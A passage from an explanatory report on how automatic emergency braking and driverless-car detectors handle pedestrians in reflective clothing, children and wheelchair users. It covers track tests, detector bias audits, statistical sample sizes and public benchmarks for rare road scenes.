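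The measurements make the Malibu's improvement look weaker. When it braked at night, it did so at an average of 7.9 metres for ordinary clothes and 7.5 metres for high-visibility ones, so the clothing didn't make it brake sooner. It did warn earlier, at an average of 14.3 metres instead of 10.8, so the test driver lifted off the accelerator earlier. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the driver reacting to the warning.

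The Tesla's daytime result depended on the driver even more. With the mannequin in ordinary clothes, the car warned the driver in all five runs but never applied its emergency brakes. AAA credits regenerative braking, the drag from an electric motor when the driver releases the accelerator, with avoiding three of the collisions. That drag reached only 0.2 g, at which a car needs more than 31 metres to stop from 25 mph. The warnings in those three runs came 25 to 27 metres from the mannequin, so the car can't have stopped in time. The mannequin must have walked clear of it, by 14 to 22 centimetres. In the other two runs, the car hit the mannequin at about 16 mph.

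AAA had tested earlier versions of the same four models in 2019, and none warned or braked in any of the 16 night runs. The rise from 0 of 16 to 12 of 20 with ordinary clothes makes it harder to blame the Accord's result on a general weakness of AEB in the dark.

### Work clothes and school bags in the German test

ADAC, the German motoring club, tested six newer cars at night in 2026: a Mercedes-Benz CLA, Dacia Duster, Tesla Model Y, Hyundai Tucson, Opel Astra and BYD Seal. According to tv3.lt's *ADAC bandymas atskleidė pavojingą automobilių saugumo sistemų trūkumą*, ADAC first found the highest speed at which each car could avoid a mannequin in ordinary clothes, then repeated the run at that speed with the mannequin in other outfits.

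All six cars stopped for an adult in a simple reflective vest, according to Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí*. Nearly all of them braked too late, or not at all, for an adult in the standardised reflective workwear that road crews, police and ambulance staff wear. All six also responded to a child in dark clothes. When the child wore reflective clothes and a school backpack, only the Mercedes avoided a collision, but it too had trouble with the adult in workwear.

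Because each car ran at its own limit, the method is very sensitive to a small delay. Suppose a car can just stop from 50 km/h while braking at 7 m/s². If it starts braking 0.2 seconds later, it travels another 2.8 metres first and hits the mannequin at

v = √(2 × 7 × 2.8) ≈ 6.3 metres per second,

or about 22 km/h. At a lower speed the same delay might do no harm. This makes the test good at revealing that clothing affects a car, but a collision in it doesn't prove that the car failed to recognise the person. The cars that did not brake at all are a different matter. The separate speeds also mean that the results cannot rank the six cars, as Fakti.bg's *ADAC* points out.

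The German results make it much less likely that only Honda and Mazda have the problem. They also suggest that the position of the reflective material matters. A vest covers the chest and back, while workwear usually has bands on the arms and legs too. Similarly, the Mazda in the IIHS test slowed for the jacket but not for strips on the limbs.

### Three possible causes

Nobody outside the manufacturers has established why the cars failed. IIHS says the reason is unclear, and ADAC did not determine a cause for any of its six cars. Kidd and Spivey suggest that either the hardware is insufficient or the detection software is too brittle to handle variations in how people look at night. Three more specific explanations are plausible but unproven.

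One possible explanation is camera exposure. A camera can record only a limited range of brightness, and a strip in the headlights may be hundreds of times brighter than the cloth around it. If the image has levels from 0 to 255, the black cloth registers at 10 and the strip returns 500 times as much light, the strip should register at 5,000. The camera records it at 255 instead, as a white patch that may spread over its surroundings. If the camera cuts its exposure to a twentieth, the strip registers at 250, but the cloth falls to 0.5 and the body disappears into the background. In either case, the detector receives an image with a few bright shapes and no recognizable person.

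This explanation would fit the Accord, which stopped nearly 3 metres short of the mannequin in the same outfit in daylight. It fits the Mazda and the German cars less well. The jacket and vest also reflect a lot of light, yet the Mazda slowed more for the jacket than for plain black clothes on the unlit road, and all six German cars stopped for the vest.

A lack of training examples could produce the same failures. Simple vests are common, so the training data may include many of them. It may include few people at night with glowing bands around their arms and legs, and even fewer children with reflective school bags. Koopman blamed a similar gap for the early perception system's trouble with people in bright yellow. The Accord's success in daylight does not rule this out, because a worker looks very different on camera in sunlight than in headlights. If missing examples are the cause, more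 recordings and retraining should help, which they would not if the camera never captured the person's outline.

The third possibility is that developers designed the software to ignore small bright reflections, either with a rule or through training examples. Signs, roadside posts, traffic cones and number plates all shine in headlights, and a car that braked for each of them would be undrivable. Such a filter could explain why two cars did not slow at all for the strips. ADAC suspects that reflectors low on the child's body interfered with detection, and roadside posts also have low reflectors. But the strips moved with the mannequin's limbs, so a filter that accounted for movement should not have removed them.

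ADAC thinks the main fault is in how the software classifies what the sensors detect. Some of the six cars it tested had only cameras and others had cameras and radar, so no one type of sensor explains the failures. Reflective cloth should make little difference to radar, so the radar in those cars probably detected something in the road, but the software may have needed the camera to confirm a person before braking hard. Uber faced the same compromise between missing people and braking needlessly.

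A manufacturer could test these explanations cheaply. Engineers could replace the reflective strips with plain white tape in the same positions. If the car then braked, the strips' brightness would be the cause, and if it still failed, their pattern would be. Engineers could also check the raw camera image, where a clear human outline would rule out exposure. Outside testers can run the tape test, but they can usually see only whether the car braked, not the camera image or the detector's output.

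### An earlier warning from degraded video

Engineers can find this kind of weakness without a track. Edge Case Research, a company Koopman co-founded, built a tool called Hologram that exposed weak detection of people in high-visibility clothing before these track tests. Hologram used perturbation testing, in which engineers make small changes to a detector's input and look for large changes in its output.

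The tool runs the detector on ordinary recorded video and on a slightly degraded copy, for example one with a little added noise or blur, then compares the detections. If the detector finds a person in the original but misses them in the copy, even though a human viewer can hardly tell the two apart, the original detection was already weak.

Suppose a detector's threshold is 0.5, and it scores an office worker at 0.90 and a road worker in a reflective vest at 0.55, so it reports both. If noise lowers each score by 0.1, the detector still reports the office worker, at 0.80, but misses the road worker, at 0.45. An engineer who reviews a few hundred such misses may notice that many of the people are wearing similar clothing.

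The comparison needs no human labels because the detector's output on the original video serves as the reference. Developers can therefore run it on a large store of recordings with little effort, and it can reveal a weakness before any car has failed to detect a pedestrian. The method resembles the search for disagreement among five detectors, but it compares a single detector's outputs on the original and altered video.

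Like that method, perturbation testing cannot reveal a road worker whom the detector misses in both versions. The CR-V's consistent failure to slow for reflective clothing might have been such a case. Perturbation testing is best at finding people whom a detector barely recognises, and it cannot show whether the car would have braked in time. Engineers still have to work out what the fragile cases have in common and check their guess with new recordings or a dressed mannequin.

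### How a standard mannequin shapes the product

Test organisations use one standard mannequin so that they can compare cars' scores, which they couldn't do if one car faced a black shirt and another a white one. AAA allowed its mannequin's path to vary by no more than 10 centimetres for the same reason.

IIHS's *Front crash prevention* describes the current pedestrian test, which has three scenarios. In the first, an adult crosses the road in the dark as the car approaches at 12 or 25 mph. In the second, an adult stands near the edge of the lane, facing away, as the car approaches at 25 or 37 mph. In the third, a child runs out from behind parked vehicles in daylight as the car approaches at 12 or 25 mph. The institute makes three runs at each speed, using both low and high beams at night, and awards points for the average reduction in speed.

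Carmakers know all of this in advance, and a good rating sells cars. Their engineers can legitimately build the same scenarios on their own tracks, record the same type of mannequin and adjust the software until the car brakes in time. But only work on the black shirt and blue trousers improves the score, so engineers gain nothing in the rating from time spent on reflective workwear. After several rounds of this, the score may measure how the car handles the mannequin more than how it handles people.

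Carmakers seem to respond quickly to ratings. When IIHS introduced a harder test for braking behind other vehicles, three of the first ten small SUVs passed, according to *Automakers Respond Quickly to New IIHS Front Crash-Prevention Test*. Less than a year later, 22 of 30 vehicles rated good or acceptable. The two groups contained different models, so the figures do not measure how far any one car improved. AAA's night results also improved greatly between 2019 and 2025, while IIHS was rating cars on night-time braking. Most of that progress could be real and still not extend to clothes that weren't tested.

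A better test could vary the clothes at random. If IIHS makes three runs for each combination of speed and headlight setting, its two night scenarios take 24 runs per car, and repeating them all in four outfits would take 96. Choosing one of the four outfits at random before each run would keep the total at 24, with about six runs per outfit. A car that did not respond to a mannequin in reflective strips would then fail about a quarter of its night runs, and manufacturers could not prepare for only one set of clothes. However, luck would affect the scores, because one car might get its hardest outfit at 37 mph and another at 12 mph. The organisers could prevent most of this by fixing how often each outfit appears at each speed and keeping the order secret.

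### What manufacturers and regulators have done since

Mazda said its engineers were already using the IIHS results to improve its systems, with special attention to pedestrians at night, according to road.cc. Honda said it would study the results of what it called "non-standard" testing to improve future models. Neither company promised an update for cars already on the road. Honda's term is accurate, but a standard test that always uses the same mannequin doesn't show how a system handles other clothing. Kidd's reply to any claim that the task is too hard was that the Forester had managed it. The Camry has since managed it too, in AAA's test.

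ADAC has called on manufacturers to act quickly and believes that software updates could fix many existing cars. This is likely if the software misclassifies a person whom the sensors have captured well. If the camera loses the person's outline in the glare, an update could change the exposure settings, but some cars might need a better camera.

The tests have changed little. In February 2026, IIHS's *Test protocols and technical information* still listed a pedestrian protocol from January 2024, which is older than the institute's clothing study. The June 2026 version of IIHS's *Future test programs and supplemental information* lists work on whiplash, commercial vehicles and drivers' direct vision, but nothing on pedestrians' clothing. Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, tests automatic braking for pedestrians at night and greatly widened its range of situations in 2026, but Auto.cz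 reports that it has not yet included differences in clothing. AAA has urged regulators and standards bodies to add high-visibility clothing to their tests.

The US government has two programmes that could do so. One is its five-star rating scheme, which was due to cover pedestrian braking from the 2026 model year. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reports that NHTSA delayed this by a year after carmakers complained that it had not published the test procedures for pedestrian crashes.

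The other is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), the braking rule described earlier, which is legally binding. NHTSA revised it after objections from the industry, but none of the changes concerns clothing. They clarify the warning signals, correct an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian and remove superfluous wording, according to the agency's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The proposal of November 2026, as summarised in FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, also leaves out clothing. It would delay the deadline, clarify how far test speeds may vary and add checks that a system can detect its own malfunctions.

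CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that NHTSA justified the delay partly with preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light. According to Land Line, the agency also feared that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles by 2029 and so would not be allowed to sell them. If many cars still struggle to detect a standard mannequin in the dark, regulators have a reason to deal with that first. But manufacturers design these systems years before the cars go on sale, so a clothing requirement added after 2031 would take several more years to reach the road.

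The U.S. House of Representatives' *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026* (2026), a bill in Congress, would prevent the delay by keeping the deadline at September 2029. It would also require the transport secretary to start work within 180 days on amending the rule to protect vulnerable road users. The amendment could reasonably require a test with reflective workwear.

Until the cars improve, ADAC advises adults and children to keep wearing reflective clothing in the dark, because the benefit of being visible to drivers outweighs the risk that AEB will fail. American crash data support this advice. Earlier IIHS research found that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. A worker who wears reflective clothing therefore loses very little automatic protection at present, and drivers can see them from much farther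 away. This trade-off could change if AEB improves at night only for people dressed like the standard test mannequin, and drivers come to rely on it.

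## Children and wheelchair users: errors that affect whole groups

Unlike a road worker in a reflective jacket, a child or wheelchair user looks different from a typical adult pedestrian on every journey. A weakness in the detector therefore puts the same people at risk each time they cross a road. Both groups are large, but they make up a small share of the recordings used to train detectors.

### Cruise's internal findings about children

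In November 2023, a month after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the news site The Intercept reported on the company's internal safety documents. The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* summarises the main charge, that Cruise kept its cars on the streets despite knowing they had problems detecting children. On one test drive, the software recognised a child-sized dummy, but the car still hit it at 28 mph.

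According to The Intercept, Cruise's staff also wrote that the cars might not take extra care around children. After simulating one encounter, they could not rule out that a fully driverless car would have hit the child. The company lacked an accurate classifier for small pedestrians, and its cars had encountered so few children that staff had little basis for estimating the risk. It also did not have enough data on children who break away from an adult, fall over, ride bicycles or wear costumes.

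Cruise denied to The Intercept that its cars failed to detect children or drove without due caution around them. A spokesperson said the software had detected children but had not always classified them as children. The company conceded that its software had sometimes briefly lost track of children at the roadside in simulations that summer, and said it had since fixed the problem.

A car that labels a child as an adult may not allow for the child's sudden movements. It has still detected a person, and some public test sets give partial credit for the mistake.

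Cruise also said that its cars had never hit a child on the road, and it put the risk at one such collision every 300 million miles. Its driverless fleet had covered only about 5 million miles by then. With no collisions in 5 million miles, the true rate could have been as high as one every 1.7 million miles, at 95% confidence. The estimate must therefore have depended heavily on modelling, which Cruise did not publish.

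The dummy test produced one collision in an unknown number of runs, so it gives no failure rate. It does show that recognition alone is not enough to prevent a collision. Cummings and colleagues found the same gap between detection and braking in ordinary cars with driver assistance, which they drove at 40 mph towards a six-foot inflatable pedestrian crossing a track. Three cars of one model displayed a pedestrian icon in 122 of 123 runs but braked automatically in only 103. One of the three braked in about 60% of its runs, far less often than the other two. Three cars of a second model never detected the figure in 120 runs. The team had timed the crossing as a near miss, so failing to brake was not always an error, but the second model should still have detected the figure.

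### Eight public detectors, compared by age

Companies rarely release such documents, so most measurements come from detectors that researchers can download. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues tested eight of these detectors on 8,311 street images from four public test sets. Four of the detectors handle many kinds of object, and four (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet) specialise in pedestrians. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian's age group and gender, and a third settled disagreements. One of the four test sets already had skin-tone labels. The study used only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden, which excluded most of the very hard cases.

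The table gives the share of each group that each detector missed.

| Detector | Adults (19,524) | Children (591) | Light-skinned (2,724) | Dark-skinned (789) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 26.9% | 53.0% | 8.1% | 38.8% |
| RetinaNet | 20.9% | 48.9% | 10.8% | 38.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.9% | 28.3% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 7.9% | 30.8% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 42.6% | 44.0% |
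| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| Average | 26.9% | 46.6% | 31.1% | 38.6% |

Every detector missed children more often than adults, by an average of 19.7 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and test set. The two most accurate models had the largest relative gap, missing children about four times as often as adults, so better overall accuracy doesn't necessarily narrow the gap.

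Size explains at least part of this. Children occupy fewer pixels, as did the pedestrians the detectors missed, so many of these children were hard to detect as well as rare. A 1.1-metre child at 20 metres appears as tall in an image as a 1.7-metre adult at 31 metres. But at 25 mph the car will reach the child a second sooner, so the same error is more dangerous.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the shortage of children in the test had distorted the result. They randomly discarded up to 80% of the adults, and the gap stayed about the same. This shows that the comparison is sound, but not whether more children in the training data would have narrowed the gap, because the detectors did not change.

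Gender made little difference overall, although the detectors missed women 1.1 percentage points more often than men. The gap was close to zero during the day, but at night the detectors missed 40.1% of women and 36.6% of men.

### The skin-tone result and its revision

The paper's title refers to its finding that the detectors' average miss rate was 7.5 percentage points higher for dark-skinned pedestrians than for light-skinned ones. That gap comes almost entirely from YOLOX and RetinaNet. Across the other six models, it is 0.2 points, and the two most accurate models missed light-skinned pedestrians slightly more often. YOLOX and RetinaNet also have the same miss rate for dark-skinned pedestrians, which corresponds to 306 of 789 people and is a suspicious coincidence for two different models.

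Li and colleagues later revised the paper and retitled it *Bias Behind the Wheel*. In the new version, they sorted images into three levels of contrast. Depending on the level, YOLOX missed 2% to 5% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 3% to 6% of light-skinned ones. The gap of 31 points had disappeared, so it probably came from a fault in the first analysis. The later figures therefore do not support the result stated in the original title. In the revised discussion, the researchers identify children and women as the people detectors are more likely to overlook.

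Other evidence on skin tone is mixed. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) reports uniformly poorer detection of pedestrians with darker skin, as rated on a scale that dermatologists use, but Li and colleagues note that it relied on one dataset. Dark skin could plausibly matter more at night, when camera images have less contrast. Raw comparisons can mislead, though, if one group appears farther away or in worse light. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) examines such confounding factors in bad weather.

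The finding about children is better supported. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. The paper's own study examined posture instead of age, in 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Eight detectors did worse on people with their legs together, which usually means they are standing still, and on people seen from the side, as they are when crossing in front of a car.

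With so many pedestrians, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the team also reported the size of each effect as Cohen's h. For two miss rates p₁ and p₂,

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The formula gives about 0.61 for children against adults in Li and colleagues' Cascade R-CNN results, but only 0.03 for women against men. A larger sample might make the difference between women and men statistically significant, but it would still be tiny.

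Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their analysis on pedestrians at least 110 pixels tall to separate the effect of posture from the effect of size. The same check on children would show how much of their disadvantage remains when they appear as large in the image as adults.

### From research models to a company's fleet

These percentages can't be used as miss rates for a Waymo taxi or a new family car. The research models process single camera images, whereas a taxi also uses lidar, radar and tracking. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less, but being small is still a disadvantage. With the lidar spacing used earlier for the dinosaur costume, an adult at 20 metres returns about 100 points and a small child about 45.

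Seeing a child in several successive images also helps, but less than it would if the errors were independent, because whatever hides her in one frame usually hides her in the next. With independent errors, a detector that misses a child in 28% of images would miss her in five successive images only about once in 600 attempts. Differences in training data, thresholds and camera resolution could also make a company's gap smaller or larger than the published ones. Manufacturers could settle the matter by publishing detection rates for children, but Waymo and Cruise have not published any.

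Crashes give only indirect evidence. In the Santa Monica school crash described earlier, the Waymo car apparently did recognise the child. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle, and that the car slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

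That comparison starts at the moment she appeared, and NHTSA is investigating what came before, including how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time. A slightly lower approach speed would have mattered a great deal, because braking that slows a car from 17 to 6 mph would stop one travelling at just under 16 mph in the same distance (√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9). A human driver who saw children and a crossing guard might have slowed down before she appeared.

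In a less serious encounter in August 2026, a two-year-old fell on a San Francisco crosswalk in front of a Waymo car. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports the father's account that the car stopped within 13 feet of her, and Waymo's claim that it would not have hit her. Both can be true. A toddler lying on the ground is one of the hardest shapes for the sensors to detect, but the car may already have been braking for her or her father before she fell. Outsiders can learn little from a near miss like this because only someone with the car's log could tell when it detected her and what it did after she fell and her outline changed.

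### A wheelchair that moves backwards

The best-known story about wheelchair users concerns prediction rather than detection. In a 2018 essay about the Sidewalk Toronto smart-city project, Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, describes testing models meant to guide automated vehicles through intersections. She simulated an encounter with a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models directed the vehicle to drive on, which would have run the friend over. The developers said they would train the models on more data about wheelchair users, but when Treviranus tested the improved versions, they gave the same result with greater confidence.

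Her explanation is that the models had learned how wheelchairs usually move. For illustration, suppose a model has seen eight wheelchair users, all moving forwards. A simple statistical estimate, which adds one imaginary example of each direction, puts the chance that the next one will move forwards at 9 in 10. If the developers expand the data to 1,000 wheelchair users, five of whom move backwards, the estimate rises to 99.4%. The added data makes the model more accurate about wheelchair users in general, but it also makes the prediction worse for one who moves backwards.

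A woman moving backwards at one metre per second will be three metres behind her starting point after three seconds, while the model predicts she will be three metres in front of it. That six-metre error is wider than a traffic lane. As in Tempe, giving more weight to the person's observed movement would have helped more than adding training pictures.

The story is weak evidence. It is a first-person account that names no developer or model and gives no confidence scores, number of runs or recordings, so nobody else can repeat the test. Later writers on AI and disability have retold it without adding independent support. It also dates from a time when prediction software was much cruder. The account is most useful as a clear description of a fault that developers should test for, and the test would take little work. They could take recorded tracks of wheelchair users, turn the chair round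 in simulation while keeping the path the same, and check whether the prediction still follows the path.

### How little data covers mobility aids

Li and colleagues left disability out of their audit because they thought car cameras would not show it clearly enough for consistent labels. That is true of many disabilities, but a wheelchair or a walking frame is usually visible. The larger obstacle is that there are too few examples.

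The public dataset nuScenes, from the company that became Motional, contains 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. Its labels include 208,240 boxes around adults, 2,066 around children and 503 around wheelchairs, including any occupants. Labellers marked two frames a second, so one person or wheelchair could account for up to 40 boxes in a scene, and the 503 wheelchair boxes could come from as few as 13 wheelchairs. The standard nuScenes detection test ignores the wheelchair category, so a detector could miss every wheelchair in the dataset without lowering its score.

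Specialised collections exist, but they were not recorded from cars. Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues (2017) built one for a hospital robot, with more than 17,000 images that combine colour and depth. It has five categories:

- pedestrians without an aid;
- people in wheelchairs;
- people pushing someone in a wheelchair;
- people on crutches;
- people with walking frames.

The category for someone pushing a wheelchair is useful because a detector may merge that person and the wheelchair user into one oddly shaped object. But the robot worked indoors at close range, so a detector trained on these images gets no examples of wheelchairs 40 metres away in the rain.

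Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *X-World*, added pedestrians with wheelchairs and canes to a driving simulator, which can produce as many labelled pictures as a researcher wants. They also used real recordings of disabled pedestrians. Simulated data can teach a detector the outline of a wheelchair, but it includes only the chairs and movements that somebody has modelled. None of the three scenarios in the IIHS track test includes a wheelchair, so carmakers can't improve their rating by detecting wheelchair users better.

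Results for pedestrians with hidden joints hint at why wheelchair users may be hard to detect. In the study by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, one detector, ALFNet, had a miss rate about 30 percentage points higher for people with a hidden ankle or knee than for people with a visible one. For a hidden eye, the difference was only about 5 points. These detectors seem to depend heavily on legs, which a wheelchair's frame, a blanket or a sitting posture can obscure. The comparison is loose, though, because a person with hidden ankles is often behind a parked car, which makes detection harder for other reasons.

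### Scoring each group separately

As in the invented test described earlier, an overall score hides these differences. If Cascade R-CNN had detected children as well as adults, its overall miss rate in the audit by Li and colleagues would have fallen only from about 8.6% to 7.9%. Developers who want to see such a gap have to calculate a detection rate for each group and report the uncertainty beside it. For a detection rate p measured on n independent people, the 95% margin is roughly

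± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For Cascade R-CNN, this gives 92.1% ± 0.4 points for adults and 69.2% ± 3.7 points for children, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance. Chance matters much more with small groups. If a test contains 20 wheelchair users and the detector finds 16, the measured rate is 80%, but a more exact formula for small samples puts the true rate between 58% and 92%, so the detector might be no worse at finding wheelchair users than other people.

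Developers can calculate in advance how many people they need. Suppose a detector finds 90% of adults, and its developers want to know whether it finds only 80% of wheelchair users. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of noticing the gap if it exists. These choices correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

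n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196

If the test already contains many thousands of adults, their rate is known almost exactly, so the first term in the brackets drops out and the test needs 125 wheelchair users. This number depends on the size of the gap.

| Detection rate, adults | Detection rate, smaller group | Needed in each group | Needed in the smaller group if adults are plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|
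| 95% | 85% | 137 | 100 |
| 90% | 80% | 196 | 125 |
| 70% | 60% | 353 | 188 |
| 90% | 85% | 682 | 400 |

Detecting a 5-point gap takes roughly three times as many people as detecting a 10-point gap. These must be different people, not boxes or frames of the same person. If each wheelchair user in nuScenes appeared in ten frames, and the detector's successes on those frames were correlated at 0.8, the 503 boxes would be equivalent to only 503 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 61 independent examples, about half of what the 10-point test needs.

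Combining conditions shrinks the samples further. Li and colleagues report that the gap between children and adults grew from 22 points by day to 27 at night, but the night figure comes from about 70 children and has a margin of error of roughly 11 points. The gap at night is certainly large, but the sample is too small to establish that darkness widens it. A developer who compares 20 subgroups at the 5% significance level should also expect about one spurious difference, even if the detector performs equally well on all of them.

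False detections are harder to break down by group, because a lamp post marked as a pedestrian does not belong to any group. Li's and Khoshkdahan's teams therefore compared only missed detections. If a developer lowers the threshold to find more children, any additional false detections affect only the overall precision.

Finding 125 wheelchair users is hard. They account for about one pedestrian box in 440 in nuScenes, and at that rate a random sample would have to include some 55,000 pedestrians. Searching a fleet's recordings takes much less work, but a search based on the detector's own output leaves out the people it missed, which makes the detection rate look better than it is. Searching for "wheelchair" with a separate vision-language model avoids part of this problem, though it favours chairs that are easy to see. Developers can also ask wheelchair users to travel past the sensors,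 as Google did with children in costumes. They then know everyone who was there and can count every miss.

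## Public test sets for rare road scenes

A robotaxi company can search its own recordings for 125 wheelchair users, but most university researchers have no fleet. They compare their models on public test sets, which are recordings with agreed labels and a fixed scoring rule. A test set for rare scenes is hard to build because a random sample of driving contains hardly any, so somebody has to choose the scenes. Some researchers score models on the rare categories labeled in an existing dataset. Others collect recordings of strange objects and test only whether a model detects them. Still others judge how the car would drive rather than whether it detects particular objects.

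### Categories that the standard score leaves out

nuScenes labels 23 kinds of object, but its standard detection test scores only ten. Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, point out that rare categories drop out in two ways. The test ignores some, such as strollers and debris, and merges others. Adults, children, police officers and construction workers all count as "pedestrian", and adults are so numerous that they practically determine the score.

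The team instead scored 18 categories separately, though wheelchairs are not among them. The most common category has 1,670 times as many labels as the rarest. A detection counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the real object's centre, and the team averaged the results for distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

They then retrained CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, on all 18 categories. It reached an AP of 0.812 on adults and 0.001 on children. The table shows how much two later methods that both add a camera improved on this. The last column comes from *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up since revised to include detectors from 2026.

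| Category | Lidar alone | Lidar with camera filter | Lidar and camera fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.812 | 0.866 | 0.892 |
| Construction workers | 0.142 | 0.358 | 0.639 |
| Strollers | 0.001 | 0.316 | 0.454 |
| Children | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.321 |

Some of the gain comes from changes in training, and the rest comes from the camera filter. The team trained the detector to label each object at several levels, for example as a child, a pedestrian and an object, so that it could use what it learned from common categories to detect rare ones. Together with a simpler output stage, this raised AP on strollers to 0.087.

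Lidar measures a stroller's position well, but the few points it returns are hard even for people to recognise, so the detector makes many confident false reports. The filter deletes every lidar detection that has no matching camera detection nearby. The newer method is more selective:

1. It projects the lidar boxes onto the camera image and pairs them with overlapping camera boxes.
2. If the two labels differ, it keeps the lidar's position and the camera's label.
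3. If they agree, it combines the two confidence scores. For a category c, the result is proportional to p(c | camera) × p(c | lidar) ÷ p(c), where dividing by p(c) stops the category's overall frequency from counting twice.
4. It multiplies the score of an unpaired lidar detection by 0.4 and deletes unpaired camera detections.

On categories with fewer than 5,000 labels each, the fused method has an average precision (AP) of 0.292, compared with 0.092 for CCF, a multi-sensor detector published in 2026. The two score almost the same on common categories. When Ma and colleagues replaced the camera detector's output with perfect boxes, the fused method's AP on the rare categories rose to 0.736, so recognition in the camera image is the main bottleneck.

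The fourth step multiplies the score of any detection from lidar alone by 0.4, which keeps it below 0.5. If a car acts only on scores above 0.5, it would ignore a person whose costume prevents the camera from detecting her, even if the lidar detector gave her the highest possible score. The fused method also performs poorly beyond 30 metres, where its AP falls from 0.370 to 0.015 on children and from 0.187 to zero on police officers.

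### Partial credit for near misses

Mistaking a child for an adult is less dangerous than missing the child, so Peri and colleagues also devised a more lenient score. nuScenes arranges its categories in a tree, with children and adults both under "pedestrian". The ordinary score counts an adult labelled "child" as a false detection. The lenient score ignores that error, and a still more lenient version also ignores a car labelled "child". With the camera filter, AP on children is 0.053 under the ordinary score, 0.152 under the lenient one and 0.169 under the most lenient.

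However, this leniency, as the paper defines it, only removes the penalty for false reports. If the detector reports a child only as an adult, the child still counts as missed in the child score. Removing the penalty for that mistake from the adult score makes almost no difference to it. The lidar detector's AP on children was 0.001 at all three levels, so this measure cannot show whether it mistook the children for adults or failed to detect them at all. Counting the children it reported as any kind of pedestrian would show which.

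The nuScenes categories closest to unusually dressed pedestrians are construction workers, with 9,161 boxes, and police officers, with 727. Each person can have up to 40 boxes per scene, so the 727 boxes could come from as few as 19 officers. Labellers marked people in costume as adults or children, and there is no published count of them.

### Odd objects without names

CODA, a test set from 2022, does not require detectors to name the objects they find. It contains 1,500 scenes from three existing driving datasets, with about four odd objects in each, and measures the share of those objects that a detector reports. Many of the scenes were found with software that grouped lidar points into clusters and discarded those it identified as background or ordinary traffic. People then checked the rest. Standard detectors trained on ordinary driving data had an average detection rate of at most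 12.8%.

CODA's design tests whether the car detects that something is there at all. But the dataset has no category for costumes, and the search favours solid objects that stand apart from their surroundings. A filter that removes recognisable pedestrians will also remove any costumed ones it recognises.

Two other test sets, Fishyscapes (2019) and SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021), measure how well a model detects strange objects pixel by pixel. The model gives each pixel in a camera image an anomaly score, and the organisers compare the scores with a hand-drawn outline of the object. Fishyscapes combines street scenes that have objects pasted into them with photographs of real obstacles on roads. SegmentMeIfYouCan uses real photographs, including 100 test images of anomalies such as animals. On those 100 images, the simple method described earlier, one minus the highest class probability, has an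 AP of about 0.28, while the leading methods had passed 0.9 by 2023.

That progress does not extend to people in costumes. Both tests treat the categories of Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes, as known, and "person" is one of them. As in the lidar test by Yan and colleagues, flagging someone in a dinosaur suit therefore does not improve a model's score. Scoring by pixel also distorts the results, because a cow that fills 100,000 pixels counts as much as 250 distant objects of 400 pixels each. For this reason, SegmentMeIfYouCan scores whole objects as well as pixels.

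### Waymo's test of driving decisions

An end-to-end model turns camera images directly into a planned path, so it may produce no list of objects to check. Waymo's dataset for such models, which Xu and colleagues describe, tests the path instead. It has 2,037 runs for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Each run lasts 20 seconds and includes video from eight cameras but no lidar, so the task is closer to that of a camera-only driver-assistance system than to that of Waymo's own taxis. In the test runs, the model receives the first 12 seconds and must predict where the car should be at every quarter-second over the next five seconds.

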